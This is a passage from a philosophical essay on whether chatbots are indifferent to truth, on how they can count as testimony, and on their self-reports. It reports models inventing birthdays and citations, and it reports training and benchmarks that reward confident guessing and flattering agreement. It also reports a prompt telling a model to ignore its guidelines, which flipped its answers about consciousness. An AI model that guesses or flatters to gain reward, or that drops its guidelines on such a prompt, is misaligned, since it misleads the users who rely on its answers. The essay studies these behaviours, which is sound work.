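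Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit, because it requires an intention to mislead. They suggest ChatGPT might have one in a loose sense. Its developers selected for text that seems to come from an ordinary conversation partner, and some philosophers connect intentions with functions that arise through selection. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which it makes sense to attribute goals to a system if doing so helps predict what it will do. In their view, someone who assumes ChatGPT is trying to seem like a person will predict its mistakes better than someone who assumes it is trying to convey facts. The same reasoning leads them to reject the word "hallucination", which suggests that the system normally perceives things.

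### Whether something that cannot care can be indifferent

A natural objection is that only something capable of caring can be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, says it is a category mistake to call something indifferent if it isn't an agent. The politician in Fisher's example could have found out what made the town wonderful, and people blame him because he didn't bother, but it is doubtful whether a language model could care about truth.

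Hicks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They agree that a rock can't care about truth and that calling one a bullshitter would be absurd, but ChatGPT differs because it produces text and appears to perform speech acts. They also treat indifference as the mere absence of concern, which requires no mind.

But if indifference is only an absence, step 4 proves too much. A pocket calculator has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and by the same reasoning it is indifferent to whether 7 × 8 is 56. A talking calculator that announced "Seven times eight is fifty-six" would even seem to perform a speech act, yet few people would call the announcement bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could reply that engineers designed the calculator to give correct answers. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on what the machine was designed to do and how it works, rather than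 on its lack of intentions.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that earlier critics, including Fisher, either missed the argument or answered only part of it. He draws on philosophical theories of function, including Larry Wright's (1973), on which a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why it is there. A chatbot could then have several functions, since its developers wanted both natural-sounding text and correct answers. If training has favoured versions that answer correctly, correct answers are part of the reason the current version exists. Step 3 is therefore much less secure for a chatbot whose developers reward correct answers than for a plain text predictor.

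### Fisher's mindless bullshitting

Fisher thinks that Hicks and colleagues are broadly right, but that Frankfurt's analysis needs more adjustment than they allow. On the standard view, a speaker needs intentions to say anything. A model without intentions would therefore say nothing, so it could not be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

She avoids the problem by defining bullshitting by the system's procedure instead of the speaker's attitude. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a sentence it has not assessed for truth. A model that only predicts the next token does this whenever a user asks it a factual question. It doesn't do this when a user asks for a short story, because that isn't a request for facts.

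In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. The reply set the event in the summer of 1992 and described him climbing out soaked and smiling in front of photographers. In November she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that no credible source reported such an incident. To her, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its output. Two replies are little evidence of this, since random variation or further training could also explain the change. Fisher doesn't rely on her explanation being right, and uses the example to illustrate the sort of change that would bear on whether a model is indifferent to truth.

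A check could come at different stages. The program might generate a draft, compare it with published sources and remove doubtful claims before the user sees anything. Or it might recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to other software, as when ChatGPT sends a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, which calculates the distance from their coordinates. In either case, Fisher says, the system is no longer bullshitting. It may still be wrong, just as a person can be honestly mistaken.

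Fisher also allows the sources to be bad, because people who rely on poor evidence are not bullshitters either. Oddly, a chatbot that checked every claim against a book of horoscopes would then pass her test, while a model that gave the right capital for every country from its parameters alone would fail it. People who learned the capitals at school don't look them up before answering, and nobody calls this bullshitting, because their learning has already connected their answers with the facts. Training might do something similar for a model, but Fisher's definition leaves this possibility out because it concerns what happens before a particular output.

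### Judging the output

In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes starting from the text instead of the process that produced it. He builds on David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who argued in 2025 that models trained for correctness appear to track the truth and so can't be wholly indifferent to it. Gunkel and Coghlan also objected that Hicks and colleagues compare models too closely with people and count all of a model's output as bullshit, whatever its quality.

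Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies serious flaws that the author had missed. People would normally call the list bullshit, but not the review.

Wyatt takes the basic idea from the philosopher Florian Cova, who thinks that bullshit looks valuable at first but turns out to be empty. In Cova's example, a diner who knows little French points at a dish on a menu. The waiter tells him it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and he gets sardines in oil. An experienced customer could have guessed what the name meant, so there can be bullshit even when the words correspond to the facts. In Wyatt's simplified version of Cova's account, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if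 and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

This definition explains the two cases, but it also counts honest mistakes as bullshit. If a traveller with an old guidebook says that Bonn is the capital of Germany, the answer doesn't further the inquiry of the person who asked, so it counts as bullshit. The definition also has trouble with lucky guesses. Suppose, as Wyatt does, that developers have trained a model only on medical articles and trained it to answer every question. Someone asks when Sally Hemings, a woman Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. If the model happens to output the right year, the answer furthers the inquiry and so isn't bullshit under the definition, even though the model has no information about her.

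Wyatt can still say that the model is bullshitting, because he defines this as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He adds that a model may be disposed to produce bullshit in one context and not in another. A model with extensive training in early American history, which answers only when it has information, would have no such disposition on the same question. Both points seem right, but both concern the process that produces an answer, so someone has to find out what the models' answers depend on to tell the lucky model from the informed one.

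### How training can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such errors first to prediction training. Imagine a quiz in which half the sentences are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Someone uses the model to sort them, and counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

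error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz sorted wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences, and δ is a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. The last two terms are often small. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one, and prediction training tends to reduce δ. If the model would sort 5 per cent of the quiz wrongly, then roughly 10 per cent or more of its output will contain errors.

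Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's and depends on having seen the date often enough. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true.

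*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by using a list of answers and a calculator for the questions they cover and outputting "I don't know" for the rest. A model that always output "I don't know" would also avoid these errors, though it would be a very poor predictor of text. The proof compares a model's output with a correct answer for each input, so it presumably counts abstaining as a failure too.

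Post-training should teach a model to abstain, and it has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. On these tests, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that never guessed would score lower than an otherwise identical model that always did. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent tests graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

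They propose to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an average score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how the penalty changes the value of a wild guess and of a fairly safe answer. (The paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

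| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score with a 10% chance of being right | Average score with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Some exams for people work in a similar way. India's engineering entrance exam takes marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

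Human raters can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention may earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. It is hard to say how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from tests and how much from raters. Both incentives help explain the behaviour that Hicks and colleagues describe, in which a system outputs a definite birthday that it had no information about. But both depend on the scoring rule, and a different rule would reward a model for answering when it was likely to be right and abstaining when it wasn't.

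A new scoring rule can help only if something in the model varies with its chance of being right, and there is evidence that something does. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on four-option multiple-choice questions. After prediction training, the probabilities the model assigned to answers were fairly close to how often answers with those probabilities were right. After reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, the model was less well calibrated.

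As Aboulalaâ says, next-token probabilities are not generally degrees of belief. But in a multiple-choice test, each token stands for a whole answer, so its probability can show how strongly the model favours that answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites older work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could also evaluate their own answers. So a model may have a usable signal that an answer is doubtful and still output it, because its training rewarded guessing.

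### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers have also looked for a signal of truth in a model's activations, the rows of numbers it computes as it processes a text. They usually use a probe, a small program that classifies those numbers. To train one, they run many statements labelled true or false through the model, record its activations at one layer, and fit the probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. They then test the probe on new statements.

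In a simple probe, the rule gives each statement the score

score = *h* · *θ* + *β*

where *h* is the row of activations, *θ* is a direction in the space of such rows, and *β* is a constant. One way to find *θ* is to subtract the average row for false statements from the average row for true ones. Suppose that each row had only two numbers, and that the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then *θ* is (2, 0), and setting *β* at −4 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new statement with the row (2.8, 5) would score 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 − 4 = 1.6. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Real rows have thousands of numbers.

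In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a small neural network as a probe and reported that it could distinguish true statements from false ones. Their title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Marks and Tegmark used the subtraction method and found, in two LLaMA models, activity that varied with the truth of a statement.

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon challenged such results. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another, by Collin Burns and colleagues, that uses pairs of contrasting statements. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. Probes trained on ordinary statements, for example, did badly when the researchers added the word "not", though a probe that detects truth should classify "Madrid is not the capital of France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a probe can succeed by detecting something that usually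 accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. They regarded whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question, partly because tracking what is true might help a model to predict text.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* identifies three assumptions behind many probes that might explain such failures. The first is that true and false are opposite ends of a single scale, which leaves no place for statements the model has no information about. The second is that people's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may not encode it as false. The third is that all the relevant information ends up in the activations at the last token, often a full stop, so many probes read only those.

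The researchers built a probe that considers every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. They tested it on 16 publicly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using roughly 22,700 simple statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half of the statements contained "not". For the "neither" category, they invented names so that no model could have learned anything about them, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

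The older probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on but worse on others. They also often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often. The new probe was the most accurate and transferred best between subjects. It also separated true and false into two distinct directions. A measure called the effective rank, which would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites and can be at most 2, averaged 1.93.

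The researchers then changed the models' activations to see whether these directions affected the output. They gave a model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted the activations along the "true" direction, and measured the change in the probability of "Latvia". They compared this with the change for random text of the same length, so that a general disturbance wouldn't count. At the strongest shifts, the effect specific to the correct answer was 0.439 standard deviations for the new probe and 0.155 for the subtraction method. Another older probe reached 0.411 even though it transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a general signal of truth.

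These results count against the claim that nothing inside a language model responds to truth. In the 16 models, the activations differed between true and false statements, and changing them changed the probability of the correct answer. The study has limits, some of which the researchers point out. The models are small compared with leading chatbots, the statements are very simple, and invented names may not represent ordinary gaps in a model's information. A probe might detect that "Staakess" is a strange word rather than that the model lacks evidence.

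Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about belief also remains. True statements about where cities are located are usually the ones people repeat, so these data can't fully distinguish truth from what texts generally say. A harder test would use popular errors that careful sources correct. If the signal followed the careful sources, that would be much better evidence that the model encodes something like truth.

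### Carrying information and accepting correction

Reynolds distinguishes whether a system's output carries information about the facts from whether the facts can still correct the system, two questions that the dispute tends to confuse. Training can make the output informative without making the system correctable in this way. People take measurements and check and correct one another, and some of the effects of those corrections remain in the texts they write. A model trained on these texts inherits those effects. After training ends, however, a new event cannot affect the model unless something else connects it to the event.

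Learning from human writing isn't enough for this inheritance. A model that learned only from propaganda would inherit the results of many revisions, but people would have made them to please a party or persuade an audience. Reynolds requires that the original corrections responded to the facts in question and that their effects survived training.

Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered the representation, the model's output changed too. But the conditions were favourable, because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is. Most writing about the world leaves out a great deal, so the example can't show that a model recovers facts that its texts don't record.

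Reynolds assesses correction for an "arrangement", his term for a model together with any tools, records and people that can affect its output on a particular task. Correction needs five things. Suppose Spain moves its capital to Seville tomorrow and a user asks a chatbot with web search what the capital is.

1. News of the change has to reach the chatbot, for example through an official page.
2. The chatbot has to register that the page conflicts with "Madrid".
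3. The check has to be reasonably independent. Another model with the same old training data might simply repeat "Madrid".
4. The conflict has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The result has to change the output for the better, and in time.

If any of these is missing, the correction fails. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that raises correct alerts when the readings drift, but everyone who could act on the alerts ignores them, so the information has no effect. Similarly, search has not helped a chatbot that retrieves the page about Seville and still outputs "Madrid".

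If a user shows a chatbot that its answer is wrong, the chatbot may give a better one in that conversation, but its parameters stay the same. Unless the system saves the correction and loads it later, the next user can get the same wrong answer.

This account also distinguishes between the rewards used in post-training. A model may track raters' approval very accurately, and Reynolds describes flattering agreement as tracking the wrong target. Program tests and proof checkers can correct a model's errors about the facts they cover, but only while they run. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker may add reliably and still have no way to tell whether today's sales figure is right.

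Reynolds contrasts his diagnosis with that of Hicks and colleagues, who blame a lack of concern for truth. He looks instead for a missing connection between the facts and the output. One advantage of his diagnosis is that researchers can test its predictions without deciding whether a model cares about truth. He proposes a test with two kinds of medical questions, some with answers in published guidelines and others that need a new measurement from a patient. Access to documents should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool with the patient questions. If documents helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between the connections. So far he has only checked the method of analysis on simulated data, so it is not yet known whether his diagnosis predicts the behaviour of real systems better than simpler accounts do.

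### What remains of the indifference claim

The claim that language models are indifferent to truth may well be true if "indifferent" means only that a model has no concern for truth, but it would then be equally true of a calculator. If it means that nothing in the system responds to truth, the evidence from calibration and probes makes it very doubtful. Hicks and colleagues also claim that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right, which is too general. The Madrid sentence, for example, depends on the facts through the texts the model learned from.

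A more limited version of the claim still holds. A system is indifferent to the truth on a particular question if it would give the same sort of definite answer whatever the facts were. This describes the system's behavior and doesn't require it to have any attitude toward the truth. DeepSeek-V3's three answers about Kalai's birthday fit the description well. Nothing suggests that they depended on when he was born, and the model produced dates even though the instruction gave it an easy way to abstain. Chatbots are most likely to behave like this when they have little or no information about a question, cannot look up the answer, and were trained in a way that rewarded guessing.

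The same chatbot can therefore be indifferent to truth on one question and not on the next. Its answers may also depend strongly on past facts but respond only weakly to new ones. With search, it might name Seville if the capital had moved there, yet still invent a birthday that no page records. If an invented date happened to be right, the sentence would be true even though the system was indifferent to its truth, and the user could not tell from the wording that it differed in this way from the sentence about Madrid.

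## Whether people can take a chatbot's word

A user who reads in a chatbot's answer that Madrid is the capital of Spain usually believes it without checking, although the same chatbot might invent a birthday in the same confident tone. People also rely on what others tell them for most of what they know about distant cities and past centuries, and even for their own date of birth. Philosophers generally agree that testimony can give people knowledge, but they disagree about why accepting it is reasonable. Their three main answers have different implications for chatbots.

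### Three theories of testimony

Reductionists, who trace their view to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that a hearer needs evidence from their own observation, memory and reasoning that the speaker is reliable. If a neighbour has often given correct directions, the hearer has a reason to follow the next ones. Some reductionists ask for evidence about the speaker and subject at hand. Others ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is harder to get because nobody has checked more than a tiny share of what they have been told.

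A chatbot user can meet the more modest demand, for example by testing the program on twenty capitals she already knows. But she has to judge each reply by the chatbot's record on similar questions. Suppose she has checked 100 replies, 90 about well-known facts and ten about the birthdays of obscure people, and that all 90 were right but only two of the ten. The chatbot's overall record is 92 per cent, which understates its reliability on the Madrid question and greatly overstates it on birthdays. A careful reductionist would say that she has good reason to believe the chatbot about Madrid and almost none to believe it about an obscure person's birthday.

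Anti-reductionists treat trust as the default, so a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, pointed out that children have to believe adults long before they can assess anyone's reliability. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another. If the default depends on this natural honesty, it doesn't obviously extend to a machine. Tyler Burge, a more recent anti-reductionist, based the default on the message instead. An intelligible message presented as fact normally comes from a rational source, and people did write the texts behind the Madrid sentence. Even on Burge's version, users have a reason for doubt, because they know that chatbots invent things. This doubt is slight for the capital of Spain but strong enough to override the default for an obscure person's birthday.

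According to the third theory, held by assurance theorists such as Richard Moran, a speaker who tells someone something gives her word for it. She takes responsibility for its truth, and the hearer can blame her if it turns out to be false. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) contrasts an instrument's reading with a person's answer. Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.2°C. The makers may have vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for that reading. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she personally vouches for that claim.

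Unless the chatbot speaks for its company as a proxy, the Madrid sentence resembles the thermometer reading. In that case, on the assurance theory, the user can't strictly take the chatbot's word, because nobody has given their word. She can still learn from the sentence, just as someone who overhears Penny learns that the clinic is open, though Penny gave her word only to Sam. The theory seems to explain what a hearer may complain about better than it explains how people come to know things.

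| Source of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" or a similar fact | Evidence of reliability | Trust by default? | Who vouches for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer (for a temperature) | Calibration and past readings | Not as testimony | The maker, but only for the instrument in general |
| An encyclopedia | Its record and its editors' reputation | Yes | The author and editors, for the entry |
| A friend | Past accuracy, and how she came to know | Yes | The friend, for this very sentence |
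| A chatbot | Its record on similar questions | Disputed | Usually nobody, for this sentence |

Of the other three, the encyclopedia is most like the chatbot, since both draw on what many people have written. But every reader of an encyclopedia sees the same entry, so one reader's complaint can get an error corrected for everyone. A chatbot generates a new reply for each user, and a correction in one conversation usually doesn't affect its replies to other users.

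### Quasi-testimony

Many philosophers hold that only people can testify. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, calls this the orthodox view. Its main argument, as Faria summarises it, is that a testifier must believe what it says, intend to testify and be responsible for what it believes, and that chatbots meet none of these conditions. On this view, a chatbot is at most an instrument, like a thermometer.

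The philosopher Ernest Sosa also compares testimony with instruments, but he thinks testimony is itself a way of using an instrument. In his view, people can learn from a good thermometer and from an honest neighbour for the same reason: both reliably indicate the truth. It would then matter little whether a chatbot asserts anything, as long as its output reliably indicates the truth on the question.

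Freiman and Miller think that Sosa is wrong about both people and instruments. They argue that testimony in general is not reliable, because people say many false things. This objection is rather hasty, since Sosa could reply that people learn only from speakers who are reliable on the subject. Their more useful point is that an instrument is reliable only because its makers and users follow norms about how it should behave. Early water and mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, so scientists had to adjust them against one another. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which people recalibrate when the clocks drift apart.

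Norms also matter in Freiman and Miller's own proposal, which they call quasi-testimony. They say that the linguistic output of a machine is quasi-testimony if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The machine's makers designed it to produce this output in a way that seems enough like testimony to the person receiving it.
2. The output conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same situation.

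The automated gate announcement is their standard example. The airport uses spoken sentences partly so that passengers will recognise them as announcements and expect them to be accurate. Elizabeth Fricker calls such messages "fake testimony", but she agrees that passengers have good reason to believe them, in her view because the messages relay something known.

Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler had proposed a stricter test, that a machine can assert something only if it can also be insincere. Some machines may meet this test. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that when a call centre's recording says "your call is third in line," the designers may have chosen the number to keep callers waiting patiently. Freiman and Miller reject the test because it would exclude gate announcements.

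They also deny that testimony requires someone to vouch for the particular claim. In an example they take from a film, a constable on patrol wonders how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. She shouts "I'm fine," and the message comes back along the chain. The paperboy is responsible only for passing it on correctly, yet the constable learns that his wife is fine. However, the wife herself did vouch for the claim. Nobody did the same for the Madrid sentence, because a chatbot doesn't pass on any one author's statement.

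The Madrid sentence easily meets the first condition for quasi-testimony, but the second is harder to apply. If the norm is to state only what is true or well supported, the sentence conforms to it. An invented birthday doesn't, so it would not be quasi-testimony, even though a person's lie is still testimony. Freiman and Miller could avoid this by requiring only that a norm apply to the output, not that the output conform to it, but someone would then have to explain which norm governs a general chatbot whose makers warn that it makes mistakes.

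They list four ways in which machine output differs from human assertion: it is never playful, it follows a script for a limited context, it goes wrong in different ways, and it does not come from a being with moral worth. They wrote before ChatGPT, and the first two differences no longer hold, since chatbots produce jokes and change subjects easily. The difference in moral worth does not depend on how fluent the machine is, and many philosophers would still accept it.

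### Whether theories of testimony are too human-centred

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that the usual theories of testimony exclude chatbots because of three assumptions about testifiers: that they have intentions, that others can judge them as rational and responsible, and that others can trust them rather than merely rely on them. Freiman agrees that chatbots fail all three. But people do get beliefs from chatbots, and merely denying that this is testimony leaves those beliefs unexplained. Treating the beliefs as if they came from reading an instrument doesn't work either, because users understand sentences rather than interpret a dial.

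Theories of testimony already make some exceptions for people. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, although she did not write them to inform the public. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person gets knowledge that *p* by AI-testimony if

1. the system's output states *p*, or the person can infer *p* from it,
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved,
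3. the person experiences it much as she would experience a human's testimony, and
4. *p* is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays the recorded instruction "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin." It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother, since the message is the brother's testimony. A chatbot's sentence about Madrid meets all four conditions.

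An invented birthday that happens to be right also meets these conditions. Taken literally, the definition implies that the user now knows the birthday, when she has only accepted a lucky guess. Freiman needs a further condition, such as that the system is reliable on the question, which would exclude the birthday but still allow the sentence about Madrid.

Freiman says that responsibility belongs to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves the question of how to divide it among them for later work. In a post on the blog Open for Debate, *Philosophical Foundations for Chatbot Regulation* (2024), he argues that companies must be liable for what their systems output. He cites a news report about Air Canada, which had to give a customer a discount that its chatbot had offered. Liability provides some of what the assurance theory requires, because the customer could hold the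 airline to the offer even if the chatbot itself had promised nothing.

Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take nearly the opposite view. People have long worried about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow et al. argue that a "testimony gap" comes with it, because a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't answer for the quality of its claims either. They conclude that machine "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

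This is plausible as a claim about taking someone's word, but less plausible as a claim about everything people can learn from a machine's sentences. Tree rings justify a belief about a tree's age although nobody answers for them, and a user who has tested a chatbot on many capitals has similar evidence. Sparrow et al. could reply that she is then relying on her own testing and has accepted responsibility herself. If so, they and Freiman could both say that the user knows Madrid is the capital of Spain and that the machine isn't answerable for the claim. They would disagree mainly over whether to call the source a kind of testimony. The testimony gap is most serious where the user can't test anything, such as when a hospital acts on a machine's recommendation that no doctor has endorsed.

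### Why chatbots seem trustworthy, and what would make them so

Testing a chatbot takes effort, and its design gives users little reason to do it. Heersmink and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe two features that can encourage trust. Users may experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something that seems like a conversation partner, and attribute human qualities to it. A conversation can also flow so smoothly that users stop noticing the program and attend only to its output, much as people look through their glasses without noticing them.

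A chatbot can be easy to use even though most users don't know what texts its developers trained it on or how it arrives at a reply. Heersmink and colleagues accept that chatbots are generally accurate and that trusting them is not always a mistake. They worry that a smooth conversation makes it harder for users to judge how much trust a chatbot deserves on a given question, because the conversation goes just as smoothly when the reply is wrong. Their argument is philosophical, and it would take experiments to show how often users misplace their trust and which users do so.

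In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what would make a system deserve trust. All of them work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google makes chatbots. They focus on systems that search for information and add to public knowledge without constant human direction. They set aside whether such systems have beliefs and require three things of them.

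The system must first be competent. Besides scoring well on a fixed quiz, it should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also keep its information consistent as things change. For example, if a model receives information that there is a new pope, it should update its output about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

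Its claims must also be open to challenge. The system should be able to present its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the claim that Madrid is Spain's capital, one such condition would be a change to the country's constitution. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays is sometimes only a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. An explanation helps the user only if it reflects what produced the answer.

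Finally, the system must behave as an honest and careful inquirer would. It should avoid false statements, admit what it does not know and revise its claims when new evidence comes in. Marchal and colleagues include "truthfulness" here, but they define it as not asserting false statements, which does not require the system to believe anything.

A system that met these requirements would satisfy a reductionist, because users would have better evidence about when to rely on it. An assurance theorist would still object that nobody is to blame for a false reply. Marchal and colleagues partly answer this objection by adding that trust also depends on institutions. People trust a scientist partly because of peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and the researchers want similar arrangements for machines, including records of which system produced a claim and under whose authority.

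### What a model outputs about itself

All of this works best for claims that somebody can check. A user cannot look up whether a chatbot's "I enjoy this conversation" or "I am not conscious" is true. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) investigates where such sentences come from, using two families of models whose developers have published copies saved during training, known as checkpoints. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a collection of text from before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2's developers trained it on more recent text that includes such transcripts, and they also released the model after each stage of post-training.

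The study covered 66 checkpoints from the prediction stage and three from post-training. At each one, Šekrst ran the same set of items, including ten statements such as "I am conscious" and "I am afraid of being shut down". The prompts presented each statement in five ways: as a direct question, in a story about a chatbot, as a quotation whose source the model had to name, in a third-person report, and after the sentence "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever." This produced about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst also counted key phrases in four bodies of training text, two from the prediction stage and two from post-training.

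During the prediction stage, the models almost never wrote as an AI describing itself. Of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model, 62 included such a description, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. OLMo 2 produced 765, but 74 per cent of these came in the story about a chatbot. The model had learned to write fiction about machines that describe themselves.

Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the standard denial from web text, but it did not. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the collection that Šekrst used to approximate OLMo 2's web text. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues for post-training, and about 4,907 times per billion in the pairs of better and worse replies. People selected the texts in both of these post-training datasets to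 shape how the chatbot responds. The table shows how each stage affected OLMo 2.

| Measure | After prediction training | After example dialogues | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that refer to the writer as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Affirmations in reply to direct questions | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials in reply to direct questions | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
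| Denials after "You are a system with no inner life" | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.001 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

The example dialogues taught the model to write as an AI, though they contained only about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in the prediction stage. The preference training then roughly halved the remaining affirmations. The first column's figures are somewhat uncertain, because Šekrst classified replies by word patterns and ordinary text contains many phrases such as "no" and "I don't". Two of the ten statements are controls, including "I am made of parameters", so a few affirmations may be correct.

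The released model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When asked "Are you conscious?" 25 times, it denied being conscious 23 times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said 19 times that it was conscious. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 cases. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak raised the rate of affirmations in reply to direct questions from 8.0 to 32.4 per cent.

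Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating such a sentence as evidence about the model's inner states. One, the reference condition, requires "I" to refer to the system that produced the sentence. The models did not meet this condition during the prediction stage, when "I" referred to whatever character the text suggested. Šekrst leaves open whether a post-trained model's "I" refers to the model itself.

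The causation condition is that the state must have helped to produce the report. Someone who hears an old recording of a person saying that it is raining learns nothing about today's weather, because today's weather played no part in the recording. In preference training, people or programs compare pieces of text, and nobody can inspect the model's inner states, so the process would reward a model's denials of feelings even if they were false. Šekrst concludes that the condition has not been met, which is weaker than saying that inner states play no part. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states. For instance, reports of sensations vary with the strength of the stimulus.

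The models have between 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, and Šekrst doesn't claim the results prove anything about those. The items also include no ordinary factual questions. A model this small might also change its answer about the capital of Spain if the prompt said the capital was Barcelona. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the instability is specific to self-description.

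### Whether facts and inner states deserve different treatment

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2025), published as a preprint in January 2026, argues that people are inconsistent in how they treat what chatbots say. Petruzella borrows a distinction between an informant, whom one can question and hold to standards, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. Users treat chatbots as informants when they argue with them, accept their corrections and get annoyed at evasive answers. But when a chatbot outputs "I find this problem interesting", people dismiss it as something the program is "just saying", although they don't dismiss a sentence about the Battle of Hastings that way.

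The argument runs as follows:

1. People treat chatbot output as testimony on most subjects.
2. Treating a speaker as an informant brings an obligation to assess its claims on their merits.
3. People withdraw this treatment for claims about inner states.
4. They do so because of the subject, and not because of any relevant feature of the particular claim.
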